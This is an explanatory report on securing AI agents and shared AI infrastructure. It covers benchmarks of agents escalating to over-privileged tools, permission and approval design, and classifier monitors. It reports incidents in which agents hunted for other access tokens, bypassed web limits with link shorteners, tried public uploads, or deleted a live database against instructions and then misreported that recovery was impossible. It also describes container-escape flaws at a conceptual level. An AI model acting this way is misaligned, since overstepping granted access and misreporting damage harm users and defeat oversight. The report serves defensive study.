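In one scenario, a user asks an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. When the agent ran on the small model Qwen3-4B, it tried the normal enrolment tool and got an error message with an instruction to retry. It switched to an administrator's tool that bypasses the enrolment rules, and the enrolment went through.

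In these tests, mentioned earlier, six of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Several of the developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

Failures made even the more careful models escalate to higher-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 used one in 53 of 544 scenarios (9.7%). It started with one in only 5 scenarios, switched to one after trying one standard tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35. At most 544 scenarios could have reached a second failed tool, so the risk of escalation at that point was at least seven times the risk at the start.

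Real agents have done similar things. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a case in which the company's coding agent hit a login error and began searching settings and files for other access tokens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another internal case, in which a report failed to upload to a company drive and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt.

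The software company can avoid some of this by having ordinary code retry a failed call before returning an error to the model. If the ticket search is down for two seconds, the model has no reason to look for another way to get the ticket.

### Instructions, labels and training

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably teach it to choose a less powerful tool. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after such training. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's rate of over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The requests in ToolPrivBench are harmless, so a model that has learned to recognise bad requests has no reason to refuse them.

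Yang and colleagues also added an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before escalating. The instruction helped, but less after tools had failed. In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues compared it with labels that show the agent how powerful each tool is. Each label gave a class (read, write or administer) and a rating from 1 to 10, and the agent could ignore it. They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model.

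| What the model received | Escalated before trying every standard tool | Escalated at any point | Finished with standard tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The first column of percentages is ToolPrivBench's own measure. The labels halved that rate, mostly by delaying escalation rather than preventing it. With labels, the agent tended to try each standard tool once and then escalate, although a second call to any of them would have worked. ToolPrivBench doesn't count those runs, so its published rates make some models look more careful than they are. For example, Kimi K2.5 escalated early in 18.0% of scenarios but used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 87.3%.

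A low rate of early escalation can also mean that the agent gave up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 escalated early in 1.5% of scenarios with the default prompt, but finished only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. It finished 32.0% with the instruction, which told it to retry.

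The content of the labels mattered. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced them with notes about response times in the same format, no model escalated significantly less, and two escalated more. In a smaller test on two models, labels worked nearly as well when 30% of their ratings were replaced with random numbers. This makes labels practical for a company that can't rate every tool perfectly, but it also means an agent may follow a false label. If an outside supplier can label its own tools, it can present a powerful tool as harmless.

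Developers can also train models to avoid escalating too early. Yang and colleagues showed three small Qwen models examples of careful tool use, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for finishing with standard tools and a penalty of 1 for escalating too early. Qwen3-8B's early escalation rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its scores on general tests. In both the training scenarios and the benchmark, each standard tool failed once and then worked, so the models may have learned to expect that pattern. It is unclear what they would do if a standard tool stayed broken.

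In the October experiment, labels and the instruction together reduced early escalation for the same model from 56.6% to 16.2% without any training, but 63.4% of those runs still eventually used a higher-privilege tool. The two starting rates differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

### Over-privileged choices without failures

Agents also choose more power than they need when nothing has gone wrong. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including some newer than those in ToolPrivBench, on tasks involving email, online shopping and files. The benchmark uses skills, which are written instructions for a type of task that also state which tools the model may use and what limits apply. In the first test, the model had to pick the least powerful skill that would do the job. In the second, it was given a suitable skill and had to pick tools within that skill's limits.

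The models failed on 35.5–52.7% of the 600 requests in the first test and 45.2–66.6% of the 1,543 in the second, either by choosing something too powerful or by giving no usable answer. In the first test, they failed 3.3–16.7% of the time when the wording made clear how much authority the task needed, but 75.3–87.3% of the time when it hinted at a broader job. In the second, they failed at least 75% of the time when a more powerful tool was easier to call because it needed fewer details.

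These rates don't measure how often agents overreach at work, because Li and colleagues deliberately made the broader options convenient and didn't tell the models to prefer less power. Their second test also counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as over-privileged, even if it's read-only. The results give mixed support to their conclusion that better models won't solve the problem. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in both tests, while Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both.

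The second test gives stronger support to another of their conclusions, that limits should be enforced outside the model. The models were given the skill's limits in plain language and often exceeded them anyway.

### Four ways to handle an exception

Suppose a courier loses a $180 order and the shopper asks for a refund. The tenant's policy allows up to 20 refunds a day of at most $50 each, so the assistant can't issue this one. The tenant could respond in four ways.

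| Choice | What happens | Most the tenant could lose to bad refunds that day |
|---|---|---|
| Standing permission | The limit rises to $200 for every ticket | 20 × $200 = $4,000 |
| Human approval | A worker decides on each refund over $50 | $1,000, plus the extra on any large refunds approved by mistake |
| Temporary elevation | The limit rises to $180 for this order, for ten minutes | 19 × $50 + $180 = $1,130 |
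| Refusal | The assistant passes the case to a person, who pays from another system | $1,000 |

Standing permission makes sense for something the agent needs in most tasks, because constant requests would slow the work and people would learn to approve them without reading. But the agent also keeps that permission during its other tasks, including any where it reads a hostile ticket.

With temporary elevation, the permission expires by itself, so nobody has to remember to remove it. A worker could grant it, or a rule could do so after checking the courier's own record of lost parcels. The expiry time does little to prevent a bad refund, because a payment takes a second. Limiting the permission to a specific amount and order number protects the tenant more. The ten-minute expiry prevents an attacker from finding an unused permission later.

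Refusal takes up staff time, but it suits actions that nobody can undo. For example, the support assistant has no reason to delete a tenant's tickets, so the company can refuse every such request and have an administrator handle the rare legitimate deletion.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues combine all four choices in a proposal they call elastic least privilege. An agent always has a small baseline of permissions, and its owner defines a wider set that it may borrow from. Borrowed permissions expire, and holding them uses up a budget that refills over time. Some combinations of permissions are forbidden however much budget remains.

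The cost per minute of the permissions an agent has borrowed is:

cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w is the power of one permission. In their example, reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and administering as 9. Each h starts at 1 and is higher if the agent has made other requests recently, so a burst of requests becomes expensive. The multiplier s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination:

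s = 1 ÷ (1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has. The main forbidden combination has three parts: text from strangers, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. The value of s is 1.5 with one part and 3 with two, and the system refuses a request that would add the third. A part still counts after the agent gives up the permission that brought it in, because the agent may still have the data in its context.

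Suppose a coding agent has to fix a public project. It has already read messages from strangers, so permission to read the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to change the code gives the agent a way to send data out, so the two permissions together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute before any surcharge for repeated requests. An agent that reads for six minutes, then adds write access for six more and returns both permissions, uses 93 units, including the surcharge. Holding both for 20 minutes would use 240. The agent can see these rates in advance, which gives it a reason to choose the narrower plan.

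In the second example, a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets access to eight private projects before its budget runs out, but the system blocks it from publishing anything. The owner then receives one combined request for 22 more projects, which looks odd for a task meant only to summarise public messages.

Parkinson and colleagues have not evaluated this system with real agents. They took their examples from a short simulation, with settings chosen to show how the model works, and warn against treating it as an empirical result. Their October experiment tested only one component, showing agents the cost of each tool, without a budget or expiry times. It showed that many agents will see the cost and escalate anyway, so any benefit would depend heavily on the enforced parts.

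The budget limits how much access an agent has and for how long, but an agent can copy a file in seconds. The guarantees also hold only if every permission goes through the system that grants permissions and counts them against the budget. A forgotten key in a tool's settings would let the agent bypass the budget.

Applied strictly, the ban on three-part combinations would prevent the support assistant from ever issuing a refund after reading the ticket in which the shopper requested it. A ticket is text from a stranger and often contains a shopper's personal data, and a refund changes something. The proposal lets an owner approve single exceptions, but if every refund needs one, the design depends on owners reading the approval requests.

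### Whether people read what they approve

Anthropic reported in a March 2026 article that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, a figure that Parkinson and colleagues cite. The article gives no sample size, dates or method for the figure. In August, Anthropic put the approval rate at 97%.

Neither figure proves that users were careless, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were for harmless commands. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably were harmless, but points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. This suggests that people object more often when they see the whole job, although they may reject a plan because they want a different feature rather than because it is dangerous.

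Anthropic's controlled study gives better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers protecting a real database might do better, but their rejection rate might still fall over a long session.

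The study also compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, decides whether to allow each command. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making auto mode the default in its own product. In March, it had reported a harder test using 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

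Anthropic therefore still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. A classifier may be a good substitute for hurried approval of routine commands, but it relies on a model's judgement, so it can't guarantee a limit the way a fixed rule on refund amounts can.

Frequent prompts also lead people to grant standing permission. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A company that adds a prompt for every small action may have less control than one that prompts rarely.

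### What an approval request should contain

A prompt that asks only "Allow the refund tool?" gives the worker nothing to assess. For the $180 refund, a more informative request might contain:

- **Action:** refund $180 on order 7731, which is $130 over the limit
- **Company records:** the order belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket, and the courier lists the parcel as lost
- **What the assistant has read:** ticket 305 and the delivery record
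- **If approved:** one refund within ten minutes, which the company can't take back
- **If refused:** the case goes to the refunds team

As with the refund policy, the facts used to decide a request should come from the company's own records, because a hidden instruction could also make the assistant write a convincing reason for it. Parkinson and colleagues recommend this for requests to owners. Anthropic applies a similar rule to its classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool results, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went too far.

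An agent's request for permission should describe the effect of the action as well as the command. A worker may agree to "clean up old tickets" without realising that the command deletes 5,000 of them. Related requests should arrive together, because a worker who gets 22 separate prompts may approve each one without noticing the pattern. Approving one refund shouldn't authorise the next.

These recommendations are based on how approvals have failed, but there is little direct evidence that they work. Parkinson and colleagues say researchers still need to compare combined, explained requests with ordinary prompts. The software company could run a small version of this comparison itself by inserting harmless fake requests that workers should refuse and counting how many they approve.

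### Damage to production systems

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said Replit was adding automatic separation between development and live databases, and a mode that let users plan with the agent without letting it change code.

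Lemkin had required approval, but only through instructions to the model. The agent could still delete the database, and nothing outside the model checked whether he had agreed. Separate databases address this because an agent with access only to the development copy can't delete the live one, however it interprets its instructions.

AWS disputes the press account of an outage it had in December 2025, which makes the incident harder to interpret. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, fix a problem without intervention, which led to a 13-hour interruption. The agent reportedly chose to delete and recreate the system it was working on. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that Amazon's AI tools had the same permission level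 as human operators, and that AWS made peer review mandatory only afterwards.

Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access, and rejects the claim that AI caused the outage. It says the incident affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. It also says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

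The two accounts differ on whether to blame the agent or the engineers, but under either one, the role allowed more than it should have. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have caused the same outage. A person might have paused before deleting a live system, but we can't tell from the published accounts whether an engineer would have done so here. A narrower role would have limited the damage in either case, and a mandatory review would have given someone a chance to stop the deletion.

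### What agents do after a refusal

Refusing an agent permission works only if the agent can't get the same result another way. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, and had often worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude reached data that was meant to require a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

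In ToolPrivBench, an error often led the agent to try a more powerful tool. An agent may treat a refusal like any other obstacle to its task, so the error message should say that the refusal is deliberate and that retrying won't help. Claude Code's auto mode tells the agent to look for a safer approach and not to try to get around the block. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user.

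The message alone won't stop an agent from getting around the limit, so the company also has to check whether its other tools make that possible. The rule of one refund per ticket already prevents the assistant from splitting a $180 refund into four payments of $45. But if the company later adds a tool that issues gift cards, the assistant could use it to give the shopper the other $130, unless refunds and gift cards count towards the same limit.

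## Separating customers on shared machines and GPUs

The support assistant's code runner executes programs that the model writes, and programs for all 200 tenants may run on one machine. A program that breaks out of its environment could read another tenant's data without making a tool call, so permission checks and approval prompts would not apply.

The software company could give each of its 200 tenants a separate machine. If each tenant's programs run for a total of 15 minutes a day, they would use 200 × 0.25 = 50 of the 4,800 machine-hours available, leaving the machines idle about 99% of the time. Three shared machines could do the same work if it arrived evenly through the day. Sharing saves even more money with GPUs, the expensive processors that run most language models. SiliconANGLE's *Multi-tenancy expands secure enterprise AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that providers are sharing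 machines between customers to sell GPU capacity that would otherwise be idle.

### Five barriers between tenants

The usual barriers, from weakest to strongest, leave different things shared.

| Barrier | What tenants still share | A flaw that could break it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes namespace | The cluster's control software, machines and usually its network | One permission or network rule that is too broad | Almost none |
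| Container | The machine's kernel and GPU driver | A bug in the kernel or in the software that starts containers | Very little speed |
| gVisor | The kernel, through a smaller interface, and the GPU driver | A bug in gVisor or in a privileged program outside it | Slower work with files and networks |
| MicroVM | The hypervisor and the physical processor | A bug in the hypervisor | Memory, startup time and less flexible use of GPUs |
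| Dedicated machine | The network, storage and management systems | A wrong network setting or altered firmware | Idle capacity |

Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. A namespace is a named part of the cluster with its own permissions. By default, programs in different namespaces can contact each other over the network and run on the same machine. These programs run in containers, so someone who escapes from a container also gets past the namespace.

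A container gives a program its own view of the machine's files, processes and network. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and devices. A program in a container can make hundreds of different kinds of requests to the kernel, and a serious bug in the code that handles any of them could let an attacker take over the whole machine.

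gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the program and the real one. It handles most requests itself and passes on only a limited set. Ethan Young and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison measured the cost in 2019. Simple requests to the kernel took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and reading small files took 11 times as long. Google has rewritten much of gVisor since then, so these figures probably overstate the current cost. A program that mostly does arithmetic makes few such requests and slows down much less.

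Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the others on the same hardware. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. AWS engineers reported in 2020 that Firecracker, their microVM software, could start one in 125 milliseconds with less than 5 megabytes of extra memory. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside a microVM still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor to break out, and the hypervisor is a much smaller program than a general-purpose kernel. Tenants still share the processor, though, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to infer one program's data from its effects on shared processor parts.

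MicroVMs suit the code runner. If it runs 10,000 programs a day and starts a new microVM for each, at 0.125 seconds per start, the startups add about 21 minutes of waiting over the whole day. The company can delete each microVM afterwards, which leaves nothing for the next tenant's program to read.

Customers on dedicated machines don't share a kernel or processor, but the provider still connects those machines to common networks and storage. If the provider doesn't erase the disks and check the firmware (the software built into the hardware) before renting a machine to the next customer, the previous customer's data or changes to the firmware could remain.

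### How a program escapes a container

To use a GPU, a container needs access to the host machine's driver files and devices. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides this access while the container is starting. It runs on the host, with the host's permissions, before the container's restrictions are all in place. Two flaws in the toolkit allowed the maker of a container image to take over the host.

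Researchers at Wiz found CVE-2024-0132 in September 2024. The toolkit looked in the container's files for certain libraries, checked that each path stayed inside the container, and then attached the libraries one at a time. But attaching one library could change where the next path led. An attacker could arrange the files so that a path passed the check but led to the host's entire file system by the time the toolkit used it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

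The attacker could only read the host's files this way, but could also contact the service that starts containers on the host and have it start a new one with full control of the machine. NVIDIA's first patch didn't fully fix the problem, and Wiz withheld the details until a later version did. Wiz also found that several cloud providers were vulnerable. At some of them, an attacker could have taken over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by many tenants.

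gVisor didn't prevent the escape, because the toolkit attached the host's files from outside gVisor's barrier. The last step, starting a privileged container, needed changes to work on some systems. Wiz therefore recommends at least one strong barrier such as virtualisation, on the assumption that any container may have a flaw.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the other, simpler flaw, CVE-2025-23266. During startup, the toolkit ran a helper program with full privileges on the host. The helper inherited settings from the container image, including one that makes a program load extra code before it starts. An attacker could set this to load a file from the image, and the helper would run the attacker's code with the same privileges. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in July 2025 by keeping such settings away from the helper. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), includes a US government assessment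 from that month that listed no known exploitation.

An attacker needs control of a container image to use either flaw. A shopper who hides text in a support ticket doesn't have that control, and neither does the model if the software company fixes the code runner's image in advance. But if the company rents part of a machine from a provider that lets other customers run their own images, one of those customers could escape their container and reach the company's data.

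### What the 2024 attacks on AI platforms reached

In early 2024 Wiz tested three platforms that ran customers' models, and on each one its researchers found a way towards other customers' data. The companies fixed the flaws. A stronger barrier around each container would not have been enough to prevent all three cases.

Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lets users upload models in the pickle format. Wiz researchers uploaded one with hidden code that ran when the platform loaded the model and gave them control of the model's container. They then reached the metadata service and took the identity of the underlying machine, which let them read secrets in the shared cluster. In a separate Hugging Face service for hosting apps, they found they could read and overwrite other customers' container images in the image store. Wiz recommended blocking the metadata service and requiring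 a login for the image store. Hugging Face announced security improvements and began using Wiz's products to look for weaknesses.

At Replicate, which also runs customers' models, the researchers couldn't escape from their container, but Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how they reached a queue of customers' requests over the network. Their container shared a network connection with a neighbouring one that had already logged in to the queue. The traffic was unencrypted, so the researchers could insert their own commands into it. In a test on another account they owned, they redirected a request to their own server, read the prompt and the answer, and changed the answer. According to Plushcap's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, a summary of Replicate's own post, the company encrypted its internal traffic and removed network privileges from model containers within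 24 hours.

All of Replicate's customers still shared the queue. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes how Wiz later used CVE-2024-0132 to escape from a Replicate container and found the queue's password on the host, with which it could again have read customers' prompts and interfered with the answers. At the cloud company DigitalOcean, Wiz used the same flaw to reach credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, and from there customers' secrets, source code and models. Both companies worked with Wiz on fixes.

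The third platform in the early 2024 tests was SAP AI Core, which the software company SAP runs for businesses. Wiz's *SAPwned* reports that the researchers gained administrator rights over the platform's cluster and access to customers' cloud credentials. An attacker could have used those credentials to get into the customers' accounts with other providers. SecurityWeek counts five flaws, which SAP patched by 15 May 2024.

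A microVM around each model would have made the container escapes at Replicate and DigitalOcean much harder. But if the microVM could still reach the metadata service, the image store or a queue that trusted it, the attacker could have used those instead. The software company therefore has to check both how well each tenant's environment is isolated and what it can contact.

### What GPUs add

Programs use a GPU through a driver that runs inside the host's kernel. Every container with access to the GPU can send requests to this privileged code, and a flaw in it can expose the whole machine. gVisor allows fewer kinds of requests but still passes GPU requests to the same driver.

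GPU memory can also leak data between programs. An operating system normally clears ordinary memory before giving it to another program, but GPUs haven't always done the same. In January 2024 Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data that another program on the same GPU had left in a small, fast working memory. It affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but they did not find it on NVIDIA's.

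On one AMD graphics card, about 5.5 megabytes leaked each time a program ran on the GPU. This added up to about 181 megabytes for one answer from a language model with seven billion parameters, enough to reconstruct the answer with high accuracy. The attacker needed to run a program on the same GPU but needed no special privileges. Imagination and Qualcomm released fixes, Apple fixed some of its devices, and AMD announced an optional mode that clears the memory.

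A provider can share one GPU through time-slicing, which lets programs take turns on it. This leaves little of the GPU idle, but no program gets a protected share of the memory. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature instead divides some of the company's data-centre GPUs into as many as seven parts. Each part has its own computing units, memory and cache, so a tenant that fills its part can't take memory from the others.

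The parts come in fixed sizes, which can waste capacity. Suppose two tenants each need 24 gigabytes of memory on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, which has 80. Each tenant needs a 40-gigabyte part, because the next size down has only 20. The two parts take up the whole GPU and leave 32 gigabytes, or 40% of its memory, unused. With time-slicing, three such tenants could fit on the same GPU.

MIG also leaves some of the GPU's hardware shared. In 2023 Zhenkai Zhang and colleagues found that the partitions of one NVIDIA GPU still shared a cache for looking up memory addresses, which two programs in different partitions could use to signal to each other. This requires both programs to cooperate, so it is a much smaller risk than leftover data that anyone can read. But MIG doesn't replace the barrier between the programs themselves. If both tenants run in containers on one host, a flaw in the toolkit still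 lets an attacker take over the machine.

Large models run on many GPUs, often across several machines connected by a fast network. Many providers use InfiniBand for this network, which separates tenants with its own set of keys. A partition key determines which machines can communicate. A management key stops one machine from changing the settings of network devices, and another key protects the network's directory of machines. The provider has to set all of them correctly for every tenant. NVIDIA offers ready-made security profiles that set and check these keys, and says they reduce the work from hours or days to minutes.

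### SemiAnalysis's tests of 32 clusters

SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers chips and data centres, tested how well "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, apply these protections. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests on 32 clusters at 25 providers from April to July 2026. The testers had ordinary customer access. They compared software versions with public lists of known flaws, looked for wrong settings, and in some cases used AI models to help build a working attack. They didn't look for unknown flaws.

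In the most serious case, one provider gave each tenant a separate Kubernetes control system but ran all the tenants' programs on the same machines. Much of the software was more than two years out of date. The provider hadn't properly blocked network traffic between tenants, and anyone on the internet could reach the program that manages containers on each machine. The testers found three possible ways to run code as another tenant. They got one working in an afternoon and demonstrated it on a second tenant account the provider had set up for them.

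Another tenant in that cluster sold access to open models, including through the marketplace OpenRouter. An attacker could have read the prompts of that tenant's customers and perhaps changed the answers. A changed answer can do more damage than a stolen prompt if it goes to a coding agent, because some agents run the commands in a model's reply without asking anyone. The attacker could therefore have reached the computers of people who had never heard of the provider.

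Another provider gave each customer a dashboard to monitor its own machines. The dashboard showed only that customer's data, but fetched it with a key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements. The testers used the key and found GPU use, project names and request counts for banks, telephone companies, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. This was mostly metadata, but an attacker could use it to learn who the provider's customers are and what they run. The provider had separated tenants only in the dashboard's display, not in the data store. The ticket search has the same weakness when it uses one shared account for every tenant.

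The InfiniBand keys also failed at two providers. At one, the testers had their own partition, but the default partition was still active, and they could list 532 machines and endpoints, including those of other customers. At the other, the testers' machines belonged to both a private partition and the default one. The testers could see 80 machines on the network, but their own four couldn't reach each other in a standard test. This provider also hadn't set a management key. It said it had rushed to get the cluster ready and hadn't finished preparing it for production.

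The testers also found that CVE-2025-23266 still worked at several providers a year after NVIDIA's fix. They escaped from the container and got full control of the virtual machine around it. The virtual machine was still a barrier, but they did not try to escape it, so the test doesn't show how hard that would have been.

Dedicated machines had a weakness in their network cards. Some of these cards, such as NVIDIA's BlueField, contain a small computer that enforces the separation between tenants. In its default mode, the card trusts the administrator of the machine it sits in. That makes sense in a company's own data centre, but a customer who rents a whole machine is usually its administrator and could reach the controls meant to contain them. Changes to the card's software also remain after the provider reinstalls the machine for the next customer. The testers checked only a handful of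 providers for this weakness and found at least one machine with the connection to the card open.

Nanos and colleagues don't name the providers whose systems allowed access across tenants, so customers can't tell whether their own provider was one of them, and other researchers can't repeat the tests. They do name Microsoft Azure, but for a much less serious problem, an outdated GPU driver. The article describes individual failures without counting how many of the 25 providers had each one, so it doesn't establish the "most" in its title. Some clusters may also have been less finished than those paying customers get, as the provider with the missing management key suggested.

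SemiAnalysis told every provider what it had found, and either checked the fixes or got written confirmation of them. The results are therefore good evidence that basic failures occurred at commercial providers in mid-2026, but they are not good evidence of how common those failures were or which ones remain.

The company published its next full ranking, *ClusterMAX 3.0*, in September (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026). It reviewed 77 providers and gave only 19 of them a medal. CoreWeave and Nebius received the highest rating, Platinum, while Azure dropped from Gold to Silver. The ranking covers ten categories, including price, technical support and security, so a medal doesn't guarantee that a provider keeps tenants apart, and a buyer still has to ask about isolation separately.

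### The replies from vendors

The provider in the most serious case had used software from vCluster that gives each tenant its own Kubernetes control system. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) replies that the provider had used it against the company's advice. The software can run with "shared nodes", where tenants' programs use the same machines, or "private nodes", where each tenant has its own physical or virtual machines. vCluster recommends shared nodes only within one organisation and tells cloud providers to use private nodes.

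SemiAnalysis reports the same thing about vCluster's documentation, so the claim doesn't rest only on the vendor's word. vCluster also knew about the case directly, because SemiAnalysis had asked it to help the provider move to a safer design. However, vCluster concedes in its reply that "read the docs" isn't a useful answer, and that this was the second time SemiAnalysis had found a cloud provider using shared nodes. The first was an old version of CoreWeave's service. According to vCluster, providers often understand that each tenant needs a separate control system but assume that rules can keep tenants' programs apart on shared machines. Changing that decision once customers are using the service is expensive.

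Private nodes alone aren't enough to keep tenants apart, so vCluster also tells providers to put each tenant's machines on a separate network and check that tenants can't contact machines outside it.

Hedgehog, which sells network software to GPU providers, argues in *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't* that neither containers nor virtual machines are adequate on GPU clusters, leaving the network as the strongest barrier. Its objection to virtual machines is that GPUs reach full speed only if the provider turns off the IOMMU, the hardware that stops a device from reading memory that belongs to another program.

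That objection is too broad. NVIDIA's own guidance for cloud providers defines a tenant's computer as either a whole machine or a virtual machine, and NVIDIA's *Performance Requirements* describes how to give virtual machines fast network access in hardware. Hedgehog is right that a network barrier can contain an attacker who has broken out of a container. But its estimate that a typical incident would reach 4% of a well-divided cluster, compared with 72% of an undivided one, comes from its own model, not real incidents. In two of SemiAnalysis's cases, the network barrier itself failed because someone had set the keys incorrectly.

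### Confidential computing and attestation

These barriers protect tenants from each other, but the provider's administrators can usually get past them, as can an attacker who takes over the host. Confidential computing runs a workload in hardware-protected memory designed to keep the machine's operator from reading it. The processor encrypts the workload's main memory, and a GPU that supports the feature blocks the host from reading the data the GPU is processing.

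The customer needs a way to check that the protection is on, since the operator could simply say so. Attestation provides cryptographic proof of what a machine is running. It works roughly like this:

1. The customer's software sends the machine a random number, so that the machine can't reuse an old proof.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software that it loaded into the protected memory.
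3. The processor signs the fingerprint and the random number with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The GPU signs a similar report about itself.
4. The customer's software checks the signatures with the manufacturers and compares the fingerprint with the one it expected.
5. If everything matches, it encrypts its data so that only the protected workload can read it, and sends it.

Someone has to do step 4 properly. If the software company's customers accept whatever fingerprint the provider publishes, they know the provider is running the software it announced, but not whether that software is safe. Each update changes the fingerprint, so the company has to publish new ones and its customers have to update the ones they accept.

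The protection slows most language-model work only slightly. Phala Network, which sells confidential computing, measured it on NVIDIA's H100 in 2024 and found that typical requests lost less than 7% of their speed. The loss was close to zero for large models and long inputs. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between the processor and the GPU, and a large model does a lot of calculation on the GPU for each piece of data moved. A service that often swaps models in and out of the GPU would lose more speed. At a 7% loss, a provider that needed 100 GPUs would need about 108 (100 ÷ 0.93). NVIDIA says that its later Blackwell GPUs, which can also encrypt the connections between GPUs, run at nearly the same speed with the protection on.

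### Physical attacks

Confidential computing is meant to let customers use a machine without trusting its operator, but the operator has physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and memory and records the data passing through.

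The processor encrypted the data, but it always turned the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. By watching for repeats, the researchers could work out secrets. On Intel's processors, these included attestation keys, which let them sign false proofs. On AMD's, they recovered signing keys from software running in a protected virtual machine, but not the attestation keys. NVIDIA's GPU attestation also relies on the processor's protection, and the researchers showed they could make an AI workload appear protected when it wasn't.

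Physical attacks like this require administrator rights on the server and time alone with the hardware, so another tenant can't carry them out over the internet. Intel and AMD both say their protections aren't designed to stop them. The protections still help the customer, because a remote attacker who takes over the host, or an administrator without access to the building, can't easily read the data. But the customer has to trust whoever controls the building. An attestation report doesn't give the machine's location, so a dishonest provider could also extract the attestation keys from one Intel server and use them to sign proofs for other servers.

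### The NEAR AI breach

An attacker who gets into the protected workload does not need to break the hardware. On 8 November 2026, someone did this at NEAR AI, a company that sells confidential access to open models. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) explains that the attacker used a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models, to execute code on one of the company's servers. The attacker could then have watched requests as the server processed them, including those sent in confidential mode.

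The hardware protection worked as designed, but a model can only process a prompt once it is decrypted. SGLang therefore had the decrypted text in its memory, and the attacker's code ran in the same place. Attestation wouldn't have warned customers, because it identifies the software that the machine loaded, and a program's fingerprint doesn't change when someone exploits an undiscovered flaw in it.

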